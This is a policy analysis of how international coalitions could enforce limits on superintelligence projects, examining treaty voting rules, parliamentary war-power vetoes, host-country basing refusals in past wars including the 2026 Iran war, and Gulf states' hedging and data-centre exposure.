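| Attack a suspected superintelligence project | Nobody | The attack can go ahead |
| Find that an attack was unjustified | Apparently either country | Probably no finding |

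An attack therefore needs less approval than an inspection. Suppose American agencies suspect that China is hiding a computing cluster, and China refuses its consent in the Council when the United States asks for an inspection. Article XII would then let the United States attack the site on "credible evidence", without anyone's approval. The United States wouldn't have to prove what China intended, because the treaty presumes that unauthorised work beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

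Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply. But Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A false alarm would therefore end only if the accused government could explain it and the alarmed government was willing to listen.

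Members promise not to treat an attack as aggression or retaliate against it if it was measured and met the treaty's conditions. The Council reviews the attack afterward and can punish an attacker that went too far, but the United States or China could presumably veto any finding against itself. Article XII, in the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also has the Council report to a conference of all the parties. That would inform smaller members but would not give them the power to stop the next attack.

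Those smaller members have the most reason to fear entrapment. The Council can invite some of them to its discussions and show them secret intelligence, but they can't vote. A member whose airfield the attacker used would have to hope the target accepted that the attack was measured. A target that had never joined the treaty wouldn't even have promised not to retaliate.

Inspections would be easier to get under the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule. MIRI's staff modelled their inspection clause on that convention, but their voting rule is the opposite. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the members of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. MIRI's Council has only two members, so under this rule both would have to object to block an inspection. Governments might not use the procedure much, since nobody requested such an inspection in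 the convention's first 25 years. But an alarmed government would at least have something to try before bombing.

The Council is small so that it can decide quickly, though MIRI's staff expect other powerful states to join it. If each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a necessary step, two members would both agree 81% of the time, but seven would all agree only 48% of the time. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that coordination will become harder as more countries develop advanced AI, because there will be more governments to satisfy. It warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military enforcement, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably enforce the limits on others. That is plausible for the United States and China, which would have given up a great deal, but a country with no advanced AI to give up wouldn't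 have shown the same commitment by joining.

### Escalation in unison

The proposed coalition of middle powers would rely more on automatic triggers. If a country crossed a red line, all members would impose an agreed penalty together. The European Union and India combined would just about meet the coalition's starting condition of 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Such a coalition would depend heavily on India, which would supply most of its population.

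Acting in unison is meant to ease the fears of both entrapment and abandonment, because no member would face a superpower alone. The superpower could still tempt one member away, so the plan's designers have suggested very heavy penalties for defection. Those penalties might also discourage governments from joining.

Somebody would still have to decide that a country had crossed a red line. If a majority could decide, some members would have to sanction the superpower that protects them on evidence they had just rejected. If the decision had to be unanimous, the superpower would need to win over only one member to block it. A mistaken decision would do limited harm at first, because the penalties begin with tighter export controls, which members can lift once they discover the error. Full economic isolation would be harder to undo, since companies would have found other suppliers and the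 target would probably have retaliated.

Force would follow a different rule, because the plan's right of self-defence permits members to act but does not require them to. The most dangerous response would therefore be the least collective, since a hawkish member could strike while the others held back.

Spreading the retaliation would then make the problem worse. Suppose a strike would provoke retaliation that does 100 units of damage to a coalition of 20 members. A member that expected to suffer all the damage would strike only if it valued the strike at more than 100. If the damage fell evenly on all members, the attacker would lose only 5 units, so it might strike for a benefit of 10 and leave its partners with the other 95 units of damage.

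The coalition could reduce this danger by limiting automatic penalties to trade measures and requiring a vote before any member used force. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a possible model for the vote. If its members can't reach consensus, they wait 24 hours and then decide by a two-thirds majority, according to *The Conference of the States Parties*, a reprint of the relevant article. In the seven-member example, that would require five votes. Members could also keep the right to refuse the use of their own territory, much as Greece kept its aircraft out of the Kosovo war. A day's delay would matter little against a training run that takes months, but a member that believed the rival's AI was already improving itself might not wait for the vote.

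## How parliaments, publics and host countries refuse to take part

A government can vote for an attack when the coalition's council meets and then lose the vote in its own parliament. It can also stay in the coalition but refuse to let its runways be used. A country can refuse in either way even if the treaty gives it no veto. Allies have refused the United States in both ways, and in the 2026 war with Iran several of them closed bases or airspace.

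### What parliaments can block

*Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn, 2010) examines whether parliaments in 49 democracies could veto a military deployment before the troops left. It focuses on this power because a later veto is much weaker. Bringing troops home is costly and embarrassing, so a parliament may leave them in a war it would not have approved.

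Parliaments had the veto in 21 of the 49 countries at some point, and in 30% to 38% of the democracies in any one year. Governments nearly always obeyed the rules. The only clear breach found was in 2004, when Chile sent troops to Haiti without asking its parliament.

Parliament's veto over sending troops often has exceptions. The Swiss government could send fewer than 100 soldiers for less than three weeks without a vote, and the Irish government could send up to 12. Hungary's parliament could veto deployments in general but not NATO or EU missions, which were most of Hungary's missions abroad. In Australia and Poland, parliament could declare war but had no say over other operations, and democracies hardly ever declare war now.

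In *Parlamentsvorbehalt oder Exekutivprivileg?*, Peters and Wagner trace the differences between countries mainly to how threatened each one is and what happened to it in past wars. Parliaments in countries with a British constitutional tradition usually have no veto.

Joining an alliance can also weaken a parliament. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia all gave up their parliaments' veto while preparing to join NATO, while only Cyprus introduced one. Wagner and colleagues can't say whether NATO pressed for this or the governments used the opportunity to escape parliamentary control. A coalition that expected to have only weeks to stop an AI project would have even more reason to ask its members to give up the veto.

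These figures stop in 2004 and cover only the troops a country sends abroad. Some parliaments can also keep foreign troops out, as Turkey's did in 2003.

### Turkey, March 2003

The United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south. It asked to station 62,000 troops, 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters in Turkey, according to DW's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In* (2003). The Turkish government agreed, but the constitution required parliament's consent.

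On 1 March, 264 deputies voted in favour, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, RFE/RL reported. Deputies came out of the closed session and told reporters the motion had passed. Forty minutes later, the speaker annulled the result because a motion needed a majority of the 533 deputies present. That was 267 votes, so three of the abstainers could have passed the motion by voting for it.

Turkey's governing party held about 360 of the 550 seats, but the motion failed because close to a hundred of the party's deputies didn't support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* attributes the defeat to strains within the party, inexperienced leaders and overwhelming public opposition. The country's powerful generals had not actively backed the motion, and its president had suggested that it was unconstitutional.

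Turkey's vote changed the invasion but did not stop it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Turkey ponders 11th-hour approval of US troop presence* reports that the American 4th Infantry Division was stuck in Texas for weeks and could not reach northern Iraq in time for the start of the war. The United States instead dropped about a thousand paratroopers there to fight alongside Kurdish forces.

Turkey lost an American offer of $6 billion in aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US gets overfly rights, but fears Turk invasion in N. Iraq*. On 20 March, its parliament did let American warplanes cross Turkish airspace, by 332 votes to 202. The prime minister had said the day before that they could not use Turkish bases even to refuel, RFE/RL (2003) reported. Many deputies who would not host an invasion were evidently willing to allow overflights for one.

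### Britain, August 2013

British governments can legally go to war without asking Parliament, but Tony Blair held a vote before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and won it by 412 to 149. After that, it was politically difficult for a prime minister not to hold one.

On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States prepared missile strikes to punish the Syrian government. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to take part and recalled Parliament. To win over doubters, his government promised to wait for UN inspectors and to hold a second vote before any British attack. The government still lost the first vote by 285 to 272, with 30 Conservatives and nine of their Liberal Democrat coalition partners voting against it.

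Many members said they remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq. Voters remembered it too, and polls showed that about twice as many people opposed missile strikes as supported them. Labour's motion, which also did not rule out force, failed the same evening. Some of the members who defeated the government were therefore willing to consider an attack but wanted more evidence or different conditions.

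The United States didn't need British missiles to strike Syria, but two days after the British vote, President Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval, which he had not previously planned to do. Congress seemed likely to refuse. Before it could vote, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the strikes never happened. Obama had his own doubts, so the British vote was probably not decisive, but it made it much harder for him to go ahead without a vote in Congress.

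In April 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without first asking Parliament, which could have refused. She argued that the operation had to be quick and secret. A government planning to hit a data centre could make the same argument.

### Troops that come with conditions

A partner can also vote for an operation, send its forces and then limit what they do. NATO members did this in Afghanistan, where dozens of national restrictions, known as caveats, kept some contingents out of the most dangerous provinces or barred them from offensive operations. Germany, for example, kept its troops mainly in the north, which was quieter at first. Each contingent also had an officer who could use a "red card" to refuse the NATO commander's order on behalf of their government.

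In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman compared these restrictions and found that multiparty governments tended to impose the tightest limits, because the most reluctant party had to agree to the mission. Where a president or a single-party prime minister decided, the limits depended more on that person and could change quickly. French forces, for example, took on riskier work after Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007.

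Caveats annoyed allies whose soldiers did more of the fighting, but without caveats some governments would probably have sent nobody. Some members of an AI coalition might share satellite images but not target coordinates, or help to defend a host country but not to attack. The hawkish member would need to know these limits before planning a strike, but reluctant governments might prefer to keep them vague until asked.

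### The long way round to Libya

In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya, which it blamed for an attack on a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. Britain let American F-111 bombers take off from its bases. France and Italy closed their airspace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Spain also refused to let the bombers through. They had to fly over the Atlantic and through the Strait of Gibraltar, which added about 1,300 miles each way and required repeated refuelling in the air.

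The refusals made the raid longer and harder, but it went ahead. Libya then fired two missiles at an American station on the Italian island of Lampedusa. They missed, but Italy had come under attack for a raid it had refused to help. Kidnappers in Lebanon killed two British hostages and an American one in revenge, although Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had justified Britain's help as self-defence against terrorism.

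A government can also oppose a war but quietly allow military flights for it through its airspace. In 2003, France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq at the UN but let American and British jets fly over their territory.

### Who lent bases against Iran

The American raid on Iran in June 2025 required little from host countries. The B-2 bombers flew from Missouri, and British ministers said that nobody had asked to use Diego Garcia, the joint base in the Indian Ocean. Iraq complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had used its airspace without permission, but it had no air defences that could stop them, so it could only protest. Iran retaliated against the American base in Qatar, although the bombers had not come from there.

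The 2026 war lasted much longer and needed tankers, bases and supply flights, so host countries had more to refuse. Most allowed some uses and refused others.

| Government | What it allowed | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Supplies for American troops in Europe | Combat and refuelling flights, then its airspace |
| Italy | Disputed | Landings in Sicily that nobody had cleared |
| France | Tankers that had left Spain | Israeli flights carrying American weapons |
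| Britain | Strikes it classed as defensive, from 1 March | The opening attack |
| Germany | Use of Ramstein without restrictions | Nothing announced early in the war |
| Saudi Arabia | Some flights supporting the war | The operation to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in May |

Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called the war illegal and barred the Americans from using the Rota and Morón bases for it. About 15 tankers moved to France and Germany, according to UNITED24 Media. After Spain closed its airspace on 30 March, American bombers flew via Gibraltar, much as they had in 1986, and refuelled from tankers based in the Azores. To Vima reported in March that Spain was the only European country whose objections had constrained operations, and even there the main effect was to move aircraft to other allies.

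Trump's threat to cut off relations with Spain did not change its policy. ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026) reports that in June Defence Minister Margarita Robles answered new American criticism by saying that Spain would never support military action without the backing of international law. Sánchez seems to have thought the refusal was popular. According to Foreign Policy In Focus's *Would Spain Again Say No to the Next Major Attack on Iran?* (2026), he asked the leader of the conservative opposition in a November election debate whether he regretted supporting the war. A different Spanish government might therefore have opened the bases, and a coalition planning years ahead can't know which government it will deal with.

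At the end of March, Italy turned away American aircraft bound for the Sigonella base in Sicily. L'Orient Today reported that the Americans had not asked for clearance or consulted Italy's military leaders, as the treaties on the bases require. Italy's defence minister had also said that the strikes didn't comply with international law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but a missed consultation was a less insulting reason to give Washington. New Lines Magazine argues that allies have learned to refuse Trump by disagreeing in private and presenting the refusal as procedural.

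The argument came back in June, when NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in an interview that 500 American aircraft had used Italian bases for the war. Italy denied it, according to Público's *Italia niega que EEUU haya usado sus bases para la guerra* (2026). Europa Press' *Irán se hace eco de declaraciones de Rutte sobre ataques lanzados* (2026) reports that the next day an Iranian deputy foreign minister cited Rutte's claim in calling attacks launched from Italy and Romania an act of aggression.

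France stopped Israel from carrying American weapons through French airspace, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). But it also took in some of the tankers that Spain had expelled, so it was refusing one kind of flight rather than opposing the war as a whole. Germany set no restrictions on Ramstein, the largest American base in Europe, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bermuda Broadcasting Company. DW noted that Chancellor Friedrich Merz won praise at the White House for his attitude. Poland said it had no plans to move its Patriot batteries after a report that Washington wanted one for the Middle East, Dendrinou and Palasciano reported.

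### Britain's defensive permission

Before the war, Britain refused to let American bombers attack Iran from its bases. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to their use for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles before Iran could fire them. In a UK government statement, the defence secretary said the change was a response to Iran's retaliation. On 20 March, Britain extended the permission to attacks on sites Iran was using against ships. The bases were Fairford, in England, and Diego Garcia, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

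The limit probably had some effect. RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026) quotes an airpower researcher who expected it to keep the number of flights modest, though bombers at Fairford also gave Washington the option of a much bigger campaign. But Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether anyone could keep defensive and offensive flights separate in a war. A missile launcher that threatens Bahrain also threatens the American aircraft attacking Iran, so destroying it helps both the defence and the attack.

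Iran did not accept the distinction. In a statement quoted by Arise News, Iran accused Starmer of "putting British lives in danger" and said it would defend itself. A minister told the House of Commons that Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia in the early hours of 20 March and that neither got close (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Trump complained about the delay and said Starmer was no Winston Churchill. But Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, renewed the British permission on similar terms in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*. A narrow permission is easier than an open-ended one for a government to defend in Parliament and for its successor to renew. It may also be easier to widen, as Britain did after less than three weeks.

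### Saudi Arabia stops an operation

Gulf governments refused to take part before the war started. On 26 January, the United Arab Emirates, which hosts thousands of American personnel at Al Dhafra, said that nobody could use its territory or airspace to attack Iran. It cited its neutrality and regional stability, according to The News International's *UAE bars use of its airspace for military action against Iran* (2026). Saudi Arabia's crown prince gave Iran's president the same assurance by telephone the next day, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Iraq had already refused. Annahar's *UAE and Saudi will not allow Trump to use airspace* (2026) described fear as the likely motive.

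The Saudi ban did not last. According to an American account in bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases*, the kingdom let aircraft fly from Prince Sultan Air Base in support of the war and let others cross its airspace.

On 3 May, Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia refused to let American forces use its bases or airspace for it, and Kuwait also suspended access, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access to airspace*. A Saudi source told AFP that the kingdom thought the operation would escalate the conflict and not work. AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026) reports that the Americans could still use the bases for other purposes. Trump paused the operation after two days. There had also been a clash with Iran in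 the strait, so the Saudi refusal may not have been the only reason.

Some routes in the Gulf have no alternative, according to an American official quoted by bne IntelliNews, so Saudi Arabia could obstruct an operation, while Spain could only divert one. Jordan and Saudi Arabia matter most for bases, Kuwait for overflight, and Oman for overflight and naval supplies. Tankers that leave Spain can go to Germany, but flying over Germany can't replace flying over Kuwait.

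An operation that needs every host country's consent is much more likely to be blocked than one that needs only one country's, even if the countries are equally reluctant in both cases. Suppose there are three possible hosts, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. If any one of them would be enough, the operation is blocked only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or about 3%. If it needs all three, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

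### Whether refusing kept hosts safe

The record offers little hope that a government can avoid retaliation by refusing to take part. Soon after the war began, Iran attacked the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Iraq, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Condemning Iran’s Missile and Drone Attacks in the Region* (2026). Later in March, missiles and drones wounded American service members and damaged tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base, PBS NewsHour reported in *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base* (2026).

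Saudi Arabia is an imperfect test because it allowed some war flights, and it is unclear whether before or after the first attacks. The British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus is a better test. A drone hit its runway about an hour after Starmer announced the new permission, but British officials concluded from the flight time that it had been launched before the announcement, while Britain was still refusing. Cyprus, which has no say over what Britain does at Akrotiri, complained that it had not been warned.

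Distance seems to have protected host countries better than their policies did. Spain refused the most and Germany the least, but there are no reports of Iranian missiles landing in either. If a target's missiles can reach only the nearest hosts, it may attack them regardless of what they have promised.

The United States punished refusals less severely than it had threatened to. Turkey lost the aid in 2003, but in 2026 Spain kept both its alliance and its policy. Governments that agreed also gained little, at least in public. Merz received compliments, while Starmer received complaints. A refusal may still hurt a government later, when it asks for interceptors or a seat in the next negotiation, and outsiders might not see the connection.

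### What refusal would do to an attack on an AI project

A parliament or a host could do little to prevent a single strike on one data centre. The Turkish vote mattered because the Americans wanted to station an army in Turkey for weeks. A strike launched from submarines would not need a host country's permission.

Hosts would have more influence after the first strikes. If the rival rebuilt elsewhere, the coalition would need more strikes, more tankers, somewhere to repair its aircraft and bases from which to intercept missiles. A host that can't prevent the first strikes may still be able to stop the campaign from continuing, as Saudi Arabia seems to have stopped an operation that Washington had announced without its agreement. By then, though, the host might already have suffered the retaliation it wanted to avoid.

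In action against China, the most important hosts would probably be Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. In 1960 the United States partly addressed Japan's fears of the 1950s by promising to consult it before launching combat operations from Japanese bases, except in defence of Japan itself. Washington has never formally consulted Japan under this promise, so nobody knows whether a Japanese refusal would hold in a crisis. The United States needs no permission to use Guam, which is its own territory, so for a short raid Japan is more like Spain than Saudi Arabia. Japan's bases would be much harder to replace in a long campaign in East Asia.

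Public opinion is the hardest part to predict. No published poll seems to have asked people in likely host countries whether they would support attacking a foreign AI project. Turks and Spaniards opposed wars against governments that few of them admired, which suggests that voters would want a very good reason to risk retaliation over a computer programme. But neither Iraq nor Iran was said to threaten everyone alive. If voters came to believe that superintelligence did, they might push a cautious government towards an attack. A cabinet considering a strike the following week would not have time to learn voters' views by holding a debate, and it could learn little from an old poll about AI in general.

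### Cyberattacks without a vote

Most of these vetoes concern soldiers and aircraft. A cyberattack on an AI developer might send neither abroad, because the hackers could work from their own country. A law that requires a vote before troops leave would usually not apply, and neither would a basing treaty, because the attack might pass through a partner's networks without anyone there noticing. An attacker that expects to lose a vote or be refused a runway therefore has a reason to choose hacking, even if bombing would do more damage to the project.

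The partner loses its chance to refuse but can still suffer the retaliation. Italy's quarrel with Rutte shows how easily this could happen. Iran accused Italy of aggression on the basis of one sentence in an interview. Italy could point to its flight records, but a government accused of carrying a cyberattack over its networks might have no records to show.

Parliaments could adapt by letting a committee approve deployments, as Austria's constitution does. The committee has 32 members, chosen in proportion to the parties' strength, and acts on behalf of the whole chamber. In an emergency, the ministers concerned can send troops at once if they all agree, but the committee then has two weeks to cancel the mission. Wagner and colleagues count this as a real veto because the committee is unlikely to decide differently from the full chamber.

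Such a rule would be useless for a missile strike that is over in minutes. It could work better for sabotage, which may go on for months, because a committee that objected in the second week could still stop most of it. The committee would have to meet in secret, and voters would not learn how each member voted. It could control only its own country's hackers, so a partner that wanted protection from another country's operation would have to ask for a notice requirement in the coalition's treaty.

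## How exposed partners hedge: the Gulf states since 2019

Refusing to lend bases did little to protect the Gulf states from Iran in 2026, but they had also been hedging for years. Hedging means staying in a coalition while improving relations with its target or finding other protectors. The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) have hedged in different ways, and none has given up American protection.

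### The attack on Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, missiles and drones hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq plant, which prepares crude oil for export, and the Khurais oil field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*, the attack temporarily cut output by 5.7 million barrels a day, over half of Saudi production and about 5% of world supply. Oil prices rose by roughly 14% on the next trading day.

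Yemen's Houthi rebels, whom Iran supports, claimed responsibility for the attack on Saudi Arabia. American and Saudi officials blamed Iran, which denied it. According to a report reproduced by Offshore Technology, satellite images showed damage on the west-northwest side of the targets, although Yemen lies to the south. President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded depending on verification". The United States then sent more troops, sped up arms deliveries and sanctioned Iran's central bank, but did not bomb Iran. Trump pointed out that the attack had been on Saudi Arabia, not the United States.

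Saudi Arabia had no defence treaty with Washington, so the United States broke no formal promise by not attacking Iran. Saudi leaders didn't clearly want a war either. Two weeks later, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told an American interviewer that he preferred a political solution. Saudi leaders had learned that Iran could probably halve their oil output for a while without suffering an American attack, and that such an attack might bring more missiles down on their country.

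In Abu Dhabi, the minister Anwar Gargash warned that further escalation "serves no one". Middle East Online's *Seeking a new approach to Gulf security* describes his proposal for a process in which the United States, Europe and the Gulf countries would deal with Iran's missiles and regional policies together.

### From quiet contacts to new pacts

The Emirates had begun hedging before Abqaiq. In May and June 2019, unidentified attackers struck tankers near the Emirati coast and in the Gulf of Oman. The United States blamed Iran, but Trump called off air strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone. In July, Emirati coastguard officials went to Tehran for talks, and the Emirates announced that they were withdrawing troops from Yemen. Their national security adviser visited Tehran in December 2021. The following month, Houthi missiles and drones killed three people in Abu Dhabi, so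 better relations with Iran had not protected the Emirates from Iran's allies. The Emirates still sent an ambassador back to Tehran in August 2022.

Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Iran in 2016, moved more slowly. Iraq hosted the first of several rounds of talks between the two governments in April 2021, and on 10 March 2023 they agreed in Beijing to restore relations. China's role gave Riyadh a powerful witness to Iran's promises, although China had not promised to defend either country.

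These contacts did not keep the Gulf out of the June 2025 war. After Iran attacked the American base in Qatar, Gause (2025) concluded that years of trying to normalise relations with Iran had not stopped it from threatening American forces on Gulf territory.

On 9 September 2025, Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region, and the attack came during talks on a ceasefire in Gaza. According to the Stimson Center's *A turning point for Gulf security*, the attack led Gulf governments to plan for Israel as a central threat alongside Iran, and to hedge more. A host state in an AI coalition might likewise have to fear a hawkish member as well as the coalition's rival.

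Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defence pact eight days after the Doha attack. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the pact, but Saudi officials said the two countries had been discussing it for years. Qatar turned back to Washington, and Trump signed an executive order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, but the order didn't deter Iran from attacking five months later.

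### What Iran attacked in 2026

Iran began firing at its Gulf neighbours less than three hours after the American and Israeli attack of 28 February, according to Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi. In the first month, it aimed 4,391 missiles and drones at Gulf states, including 2,156 at the Emirates, and 930 at Israel, according to Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran's missiles and drones*. Iranian officials said they were attacking only American bases, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran unlawful strikes across Gulf endanger civilians* (2026) found that many attacks hit homes, hotels, airports and embassies.

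ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counts 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure by the end of July, nearly half of them on energy facilities. Abqaiq was on fire again on 27 July.

| Country | 28 February to 8 April | 9 April to 17 June | 18 June to end of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 32 | 1 | 10 |
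| Bahrain | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Qatar | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Oman | 7 | 1 | 0 |

ACLED links the Emirati figures to a change of policy. After the April ceasefire, the Emirates restored flights and trade with Iran while keeping their ties to the United States and Israel. Kuwait and Bahrain stayed hostile and attacked Iran themselves in early July.

The Emirates received 31% of the attacks in the first period. If each of the 18 attacks in the last period had also had a 31% chance of hitting them, they would have had about a 0.1% chance of escaping all 18. For Qatar, which received 7% of the attacks in the first period, the same calculation gives about 25%, so luck could explain why it wasn't attacked that summer. Iran doesn't choose targets at random, though, and it may have been punishing Kuwait and Bahrain more than rewarding the Emirates. Still, this is the best evidence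 that hedging during a war can protect a host, at least for six weeks.

The attacks have continued. On 18 November, Gulf countries reported intercepting missiles and drones from Iran and the Houthis after an American strike on an Iranian island (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*). *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Houthis were targeting Riyadh by 6 December.

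### How far the Gulf states have moved

Officials and analysts interviewed for *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) said the war had badly damaged Gulf confidence in American protection. On 7 August, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan signed a pact in Mecca that treats an attack on one as an attack on all, according to *Saudi Arabia, Turkiye and Pakistan sign Makkah joint defense agreement* (Arab News, 2026). Eyal (2026), in *Turkey joins Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in 'Mecca Pact' hedge*, interpreted the pact as insurance against the limits of American help. Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a separate defence agreement around the start of December, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).

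Roll (2026), in *Why the Gulf Monarchies Will Not Turn Away from the United States*, gives good reasons to think this hedging is not a change of sides. Gulf states relied on American Patriot and THAAD batteries to shoot down Iranian missiles, and replacing American equipment and training would take decades. China stayed neutral, and Pakistan and Turkey gave no meaningful military help, despite Pakistan's 2025 pact with Saudi Arabia. Gulf sovereign wealth funds have an estimated $2 trillion invested in the United States, and in the first half of 2026 they put nearly half of their newly committed capital there. Roll expects the monarchies to seek more influence in Washington.

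Some analysts want the Gulf states to go further. Chatham House's *A new security strategy for the Gulf Arab states* (2026) proposes a non-aggression pact with Iran, closer defence cooperation within the Gulf, and a more advisory role for the United States. No Gulf government has yet adopted that programme.

### Which fear, if either, explains the hedging?

Fear of abandonment could explain why the Gulf states have sought both new protectors and firmer American promises. RUSI's *The Gulf's Zeitenwende Moment* calls the American conduct a betrayal of security guarantees. ACLED mentions reports that the Americans, short of interceptors, let through some projectiles that did not threaten American forces. A government that believed those reports would have reason to look for help elsewhere.

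But the Gulf states also feared entrapment, since they tried to stop the United States from fighting Iran. In November, as Israel pressed Trump for a joint air campaign, Gulf officials worked with Pakistan and Turkey to prevent a return to all-out war, according to AsiaOne's *Mideast nations ramp up efforts to avert all-out war* (2026). Responsible Statecraft argues that American guarantees entangled the Gulf states, since Iran attacked all of them, including those that had tried to mediate. Cook, in *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War*, explains that Iran hurt them so that they would press Washington to stop. Cook also thought that once the war had begun, they needed Trump to win it, so a state can fear entrapment before a war and abandonment during it.

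Economic plans matter too, because tourists, airlines and investors avoid countries under missile fire. But Saudi Arabia's plan, Vision 2030, did not produce a policy of conciliation by itself. Riyadh announced it in 2016, the year it broke with Iran, and went on fighting in Yemen for years. The plan probably made Riyadh more anxious to avoid attacks once Abqaiq had shown how easily they could succeed.

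Ordinary diversification explains the least about why the Gulf states hedged. China became their largest trading partner because it buys a great deal of oil, and that would have happened even if they had never doubted American protection. Trade does not explain why the Emirates sent coastguard officials to Tehran within weeks of the tanker attacks, or why Saudi Arabia wanted a defence pact with Pakistan.

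Some hedging may also be a bargaining tactic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Saudi leaders can threaten to move closer to China, but will lose credibility if they never act. It expects them to ask for stronger American guarantees in return for bases. Even so, fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment together fit the record better than any other explanation. Snyder's theory treats support for an ally and distance from it as alternatives, but the Gulf states asked Washington for more protection while trying to give Iran less reason to attack them. Guzansky and Tira (2026), in *The War with Iran from the Perspective of the Gulf States*, expect them to keep hedging because they have no better option.

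### Data centres as an asset and a target

A country that hosts American data centres has something Washington may want to protect. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the United States as relying on the Gulf to expand its computing quickly, and the Gulf as relying on American chips. Brookings warns that a host could gain leverage over American decisions, because such expensive facilities would be slow to move. If large training clusters became concentrated abroad, Washington might take on new commitments to defend them.

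The same buildings attract attacks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities, hitting two in the Emirates directly and striking near the third, in Bahrain, according to AGSI. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that another strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation in April, and that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed it with cruise missiles. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence work. In September, Amazon still could not restore that site or one of its Emirati zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

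Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. This was sensible advice but unwelcome to the hosts, because it showed that the United States could manage without those sites. Brookings distinguishes training models from running them for users. A site that runs models may be as easy to bomb as a huge training cluster but much easier to replace, so its host could take on much of the danger without gaining much claim to protection. Hardened buildings and air defences would help, but Brookings doubts they can reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

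A host could reduce the danger by banning military work from its data centres and telling the rival so. But the rival might not believe it, and Washington would value the host less. If the coalition and the rival were in dispute over AI itself, the ban might not help at all, since the rival could object to any site that trained advanced models.

The strikes have not ended the Gulf's AI plans, and Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to conclude that they have. But the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the intended first tenant of a vast complex in Abu Dhabi, had not signed a lease by mid-September. The company did not explain why, so the war may be only part of the reason.

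### Hedging between AI suppliers

Countries far from Iran are also hedging over AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists using AI from several countries as one of four reasonable strategies, alongside specialising, aligning with a superpower and pooling resources. In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, Tran argues that governments delay commitments partly because they can't tell which technology or rules will prevail, which is a reason to hedge even without a fear of war.

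American policy has given the Gulf states another reason to hedge. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. An ally whose hospitals or army relied on them would have lost access too.

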